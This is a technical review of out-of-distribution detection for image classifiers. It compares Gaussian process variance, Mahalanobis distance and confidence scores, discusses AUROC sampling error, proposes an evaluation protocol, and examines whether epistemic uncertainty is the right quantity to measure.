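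*Plex* also shows why a Gaussian process layer should be compared with a strong score. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pretrained transformer scored by its top class probability had an AUROC of 0.929 with an ordinary last layer and 0.927 with a Gaussian process last layer. Keeping the ordinary layer and switching to the Mahalanobis distance raised the AUROC to 0.982. On features this good, changing the score made a much larger difference than adding the Gaussian process layer. The test did not use the layer's posterior variance as a score, so it does not show how well that would have done.

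### Sampling error

Small test sets add another source of error. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give an approximate formula for the standard error of an AUROC. If A is the AUROC and there are n images of each kind, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2\right)}{n^2}}$$

The table gives the standard error for test sets the size of GPP's (128 images of each kind on ImageNet and 1,024 on 3D Shapes) and for one the size of a large benchmark.

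| AUROC | 128 of each | 1,024 of each | 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With 128 in-distribution and 128 out-of-distribution images, a measured AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with true values from about 0.92 to 0.98. If two detectors were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs would be 0.020, and a lead of less than about 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

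When two detectors are tested on the same images, the same ones tend to be difficult for both, which makes the difference between their AUROCs more certain. If the errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.009, compared with 0.020 if they are uncorrelated. Researchers can estimate this standard error with a paired bootstrap. They draw images at random with replacement, compute both AUROCs on the same draw, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the difference varies.

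If the noise images all get nearly the same score, the formula underestimates the standard error. The correct value at 0.95 is then √(0.95 × 0.05 / 128) = 0.019, and only more ID images would reduce it.

None of these figures shows how much the result depends on which few examples were used to fit the detector. A probe fitted to one typical dog and one typical snake may do much better than one fitted to two odd photographs. To measure this effect, researchers have to repeat the whole experiment with different examples. Wang and colleagues tested ten pairs of ImageNet categories, and good results on all ten are stronger evidence for a detector than the standard error for a single pair would suggest.

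### A short protocol

1. Give every detector the same frozen features and the same ID examples. If a method has to train its own network, also test the standard scores on that network.
2. Include the top class probability, energy, nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with normalised features and a regularised covariance. With two classes, drop energy if it only repeats the ranking of the top class probability.
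3. Test the Gaussian process with its variance alone and with its mean alone, to find out which of them does the work.
4. Choose all settings before looking at the OOD test sets, and spend the same effort on the baselines as on the new method.
5. Use near and far OOD sets with no known objects in them, and report each set separately. If noise is one of them, add the contrast rule as a baseline.
6. Compute the AUROC from the raw scores. If it is well below 0.5, look for a reversed sign, and if it is exactly 0.5, look for identical scores.
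7. Report FPR95 as well, with paired bootstrap intervals for the differences between detectors. With few training examples, repeat the experiment with new ones.
8. Publish the score of every test image, so that others can recompute the results.

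## Whether epistemic uncertainty is the right quantity to measure

Epistemic uncertainty can reveal OOD inputs only if the plausible classifiers agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, because the prior determines how much the data in one region constrain the model's predictions in another.

### The case for disagreement

In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), Ancell, Bennett and colleagues give the usual argument that epistemic uncertainty should be high for OOD inputs because adding them to the training set would have reduced it.

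They trained a Bayesian neural network on 10,000 artificial greyscale images. Half showed only noise and half showed a bright spot on noise, and the network had to predict the spot's amplitude. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of 100 predictions with different sampled weights. Epistemic uncertainty was low for images without a spot, which all look alike and made up half the training set. It was highest for amplitudes between 10 and 15, where the spot is clear but small, so its position changes the image a lot. Aleatoric uncertainty was highest for faint or missing spots, which are hard to tell apart.

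The two uncertainties therefore measured different things here. Ancell and colleagues also report that epistemic uncertainty detected corrupted images about as well as a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. However, the images with amplitudes between 10 and 15 were in-distribution. A detector with a low threshold would flag them first, because its score measures how well the training data cover an image, not which distribution the image came from.

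### When the variance follows the density

D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs. How accurate this is depends on the noise variance σ_n². If σ_n² is much larger than the number of training inputs within a few length-scales of each other, K + σ_n²I is nearly equal to σ_n²I. With a prior variance of 1, the regression variance is then

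$$V[f_*] \approx 1-\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{|x_*-x_i|^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The sum is a kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor. With little noise, the variance measures coverage instead. Suppose 100 training inputs lie at one point and another lies far away. A density estimate with the same kernel is about 61 times as high at a new input one length-scale from the 100 as it is at the isolated input. The table gives the exact variances.

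| Noise variance | One length-scale from the 100 inputs | At the isolated input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.646 | 0.800 |
| 101 | 0.817 | 0.990 |

In the last two rows, but not the top one, the location with the higher variance is also the one with the lower density. Laplace's method treats a class label as an observation with a noise variance of at least 4, so the density argument may work better for classification than for regression with little noise. This advantage disappears once even the sparse regions contain many training inputs. With ten inputs at the isolated location and a noise variance of 4, the variance there falls to 0.286, and ranking the locations by variance again gives the wrong order.

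D'Angelo and Henning also used the uncertainty to generate data. They trained a Gaussian process on the left half of a curve, sampled new inputs mostly where its uncertainty was low, and labelled them with its predictions. They then trained it on the right half together with these artificial points. The result looked much like that of a model trained on both halves at once.

This is good evidence for the density argument in one dimension, but the method would not work for images. The method draws an input with probability proportional to exp(−σ), where σ is the posterior standard deviation. If σ is 0 at the data and 1 far away, an input at the data is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a distant one. That ratio is enough on a short interval, but almost every possible image is far from the training images, so nearly all the samples would be far from them too.

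### Two hypotheses and unlimited data

A thought experiment by D'Angelo and Henning shows how the argument for disagreement can fail. Suppose only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to rule out h, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs unlike any in the training data.

For example, let g give class +1 a probability of 0.9 everywhere and let h give it 0.1. Before any data, the mutual information is 0.53 bits at every input. Three +1 labels make g 729 times as likely as h, and the mutual information falls to 0.003 bits, again at every input. A detector that scores inputs by their mutual information therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set.

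The lack of uncertainty is justified if g and h really are the only possibilities, because the predictions far from the data are then correct. It becomes dangerous when the true function is neither g nor h, because epistemic uncertainty covers only the functions that the prior allows.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about large training sets in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They say that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior over a network's weights collapses to a single point and epistemic uncertainty disappears. OOD inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OOD.

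In one experiment, a linear layer learned to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 network, and Laplace's method approximated the posterior over its weights. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fitted classifier. The plots show the top class probability under the posterior, so the experiment does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

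The argument is correct for a Bayesian linear layer, which is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Suppose the n training inputs are all at 1 or −1 and the noise variance is 1. With the kernel xx′, the posterior variance at x = 10 is 100/(n + 1), so it falls from 0.99 with 100 training inputs to 0.01 with 10,000, although no input is near 10.

The argument fails for some local kernels, meaning kernels whose correlations fall to zero with distance. One example is the exponential kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), the roughest of the common Matérn kernels. If noise-free observations fill the interval from −1 to 1, the variance at a distance d beyond the interval is 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ), which is 0.86 at one length-scale. More observations within the interval do not reduce it.

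The RBF kernel is a borderline case because its functions are so smooth that exact knowledge of one on any interval determines it everywhere. In theory, then, the variance falls to zero everywhere, but this hardly matters in practice. Suppose we know the function's value and its first m derivatives at one point. The fraction of the prior variance that remains d length-scales away equals the probability that a Poisson variable with mean d² exceeds m. With ten derivatives, this fraction is 0.29 at three length-scales and still 1.00 at ten. Reducing it to about half at ten length-scales would take 100 derivatives, which cannot be determined from noisy data.

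D'Angelo and Henning note that uncertainty outside the region of the training data may remain even with unlimited data from the task. They question whether "epistemic" is the right word for uncertainty that such data cannot reduce.

The objection therefore applies to Bayesian networks with a fixed number of weights and to Gaussian processes with a linear or cosine kernel, including GPP. It also applies to SNGP, whose approximation of the RBF kernel has only 1,024 weights per class. It largely doesn't apply to an exact Gaussian process with a local kernel if the kernel settings stay fixed. If the user refits them as the data grow, the prior variance can shrink, as it did in the experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues.

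### Uncertainty about labels

Li and colleagues mainly argue that any score based on class probabilities measures uncertainty about which known label is right, while the goal of OOD detection is to determine whether the input came from another distribution. This uncertainty can be high for an in-distribution input and low for an OOD one.

Some ID inputs have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and people who checked them accepted more than one label. Classifiers were considerably less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from the unseen classes in ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6.

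Other inputs are OOD but receive a confident label. A small network trained on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. On larger networks, the top class probability accepted most OOD images at the usual threshold. Its FPR95 averaged 66.5 per cent over 14 networks and three OOD sets. Better networks reduced the problem without removing it:

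| FPR95 of the top class probability | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| Largest DINOv2 network | 56.2% | 48.0% | 44.8% |

Li and colleagues treat the "striped" images in Textures as an example of clear failure on OOD data, but this example is weaker than it looks. All the scores did about as badly as chance on these images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues found often show zebras. Zebra is an ImageNet class, so confidence is justified on the images that show one.

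None of these tests measured disagreement between classifiers. For a Gaussian process, they are evidence against using entropy and the top class probability, but not direct evidence against using the posterior variance. In regression with fixed hyperparameters, the variance does not depend on the labels, so ambiguous training images cannot raise it. Under a local kernel, an input whose features are far from the training features gets a high variance, even if the classifier assigns one label a high probability.

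### Origin or reliability?

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that many users want to know whether they can trust the label, not where the input came from. They need to check a photograph with several plausible labels even if it is in-distribution, but they don't need to check a blurred photograph of a dog that the classifier recognises.

Li and colleagues tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they used SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, as the OOD data, the model accepted 95 or 96 per cent of the examples with each of four confidence scores. SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift. If the model labels the examples correctly, accepting them is a failure only for someone who wants to know which dataset they came from. Accepting the dogs labelled as trucks is also a failure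 for someone who only wants correct labels.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) supports the reply, at least on ImageNet. As the image corruption grew more severe, accuracy fell below 25 per cent, but the AUROC for separating wrong labels from right ones stayed almost constant. Nearly all the methods tested behaved like this. On CIFAR-10, however, the AUROC fell along with the accuracy.

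This evidence supports measuring uncertainty in general more than epistemic uncertainty in particular. On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, most methods detected wrong labels about as well as a plain network's confidence did, with AUROCs within 0.014 of it. The cause of the uncertainty makes little difference if the aim is to avoid wrong labels, but it matters when the user can choose between remedies. More training examples would help with an unfamiliar animal, while a sharper photograph would help with a blurred one.

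### Whether the two uncertainties separate in practice

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods on the same networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including SNGP and its Gaussian process layer without spectral normalization, give a distribution over class probabilities. For each of these, they computed the expected entropy as the aleatoric score and the mutual information as the epistemic score, then measured how similarly the two scores ranked the test images.

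The rankings were nearly the same. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Mutual information itself explains part of the overlap. With two classes, a logistic link and a small latent variance V, it is approximately

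$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\,p(1-p)$$

in natural units, where p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the label is ambiguous. A familiar, ambiguous input with V = 0.01 and p = 0.5 has a mutual information of 0.00125. An unfamiliar one with ten times the variance but p = 0.99 has only 0.0005. If V is about the same for all inputs, mutual information ranks them exactly as the aleatoric score does.

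This could easily happen in the benchmark's Gaussian process layers. In Mucsányi and colleagues' formula, every training image reduces the variance by the full amount, whatever its predicted probability. With 1,024 random features and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the variance would be about 0.0008 for any input if the training images covered all directions evenly. Real features are less even, so this is only a possible explanation. The posterior variance of an exact Gaussian process with a local kernel has no factor p(1 − p) and does not shrink in this way.

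The benchmark also tested the scores as OOD detectors, with corrupted ImageNet photographs as the OOD images. For the Gaussian process layer, expected entropy clearly beat the disagreement scores. Across the twelve methods, the aleatoric score was almost always better than the epistemic one. An ensemble of output layers on one shared network was the best of the twelve methods when it used a different score, but with mutual information it did no better than a plain network.

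These results count strongly against the usual method of approximating a posterior and computing the mutual information, but they are less informative about unseen classes. Corruption removes detail and can make the photograph itself ambiguous, which favours aleatoric scores. A test with sharp photographs of unknown animals could give a different result.

Two separate scores kept the uncertainties apart better, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of a plain network. The Mahalanobis distance was also the best detector at the corruption level used in this test, but Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same corruptions. Ensembles were better than it at the next level, and even the plain network was better at the two highest levels. DDU, which also measures density in feature space but was not tuned this way, was the worst detector,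 with an AUROC of 0.675.

### Objections that local kernels do not escape

A local kernel cannot separate inputs with the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it mapped dogs to almost the same region as cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A Gaussian process on these features would probably do about as badly, even with a good posterior.

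To estimate how common such overlap is, they trained a linear classifier directly on ID and OOD features. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below 1. They call this gap irreducible for any detector that uses the features. This claim is too strong, because an RBF kernel can separate a ring of ID inputs from OOD inputs in its centre, which a linear classifier cannot do.

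Irrelevant differences between inputs can also make it harder to detect the ones that distinguish OOD data. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given OOD set from the ID data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. An RBF kernel with a single length-scale has the same weakness because it adds up the differences in all directions. The ID data alone are not enough to determine which directions to keep.

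Even a perfect density estimate would not be enough to determine whether an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the training data provide information only about the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while using x itself as the score gives 0.921.

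However, using x as the score works only because the OOD inputs are on the right. If their mean were −2, x would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the density would still have 0.855. A density score, or the variance of a Gaussian process with a local kernel, is somewhat less accurate on a known kind of OOD input than a score chosen for it, but it can detect OOD inputs in every direction. This seems a sensible choice for a user who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect.

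Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but their experiments show how hard this is without knowing that distribution. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on a large set of outliers. It detected most unseen classes better, but its accuracy on shifted images of known classes fell by over 10 per cent. A local kernel needs no OOD examples, but it relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, which was false for the dogs to which the network gave cat-like features.
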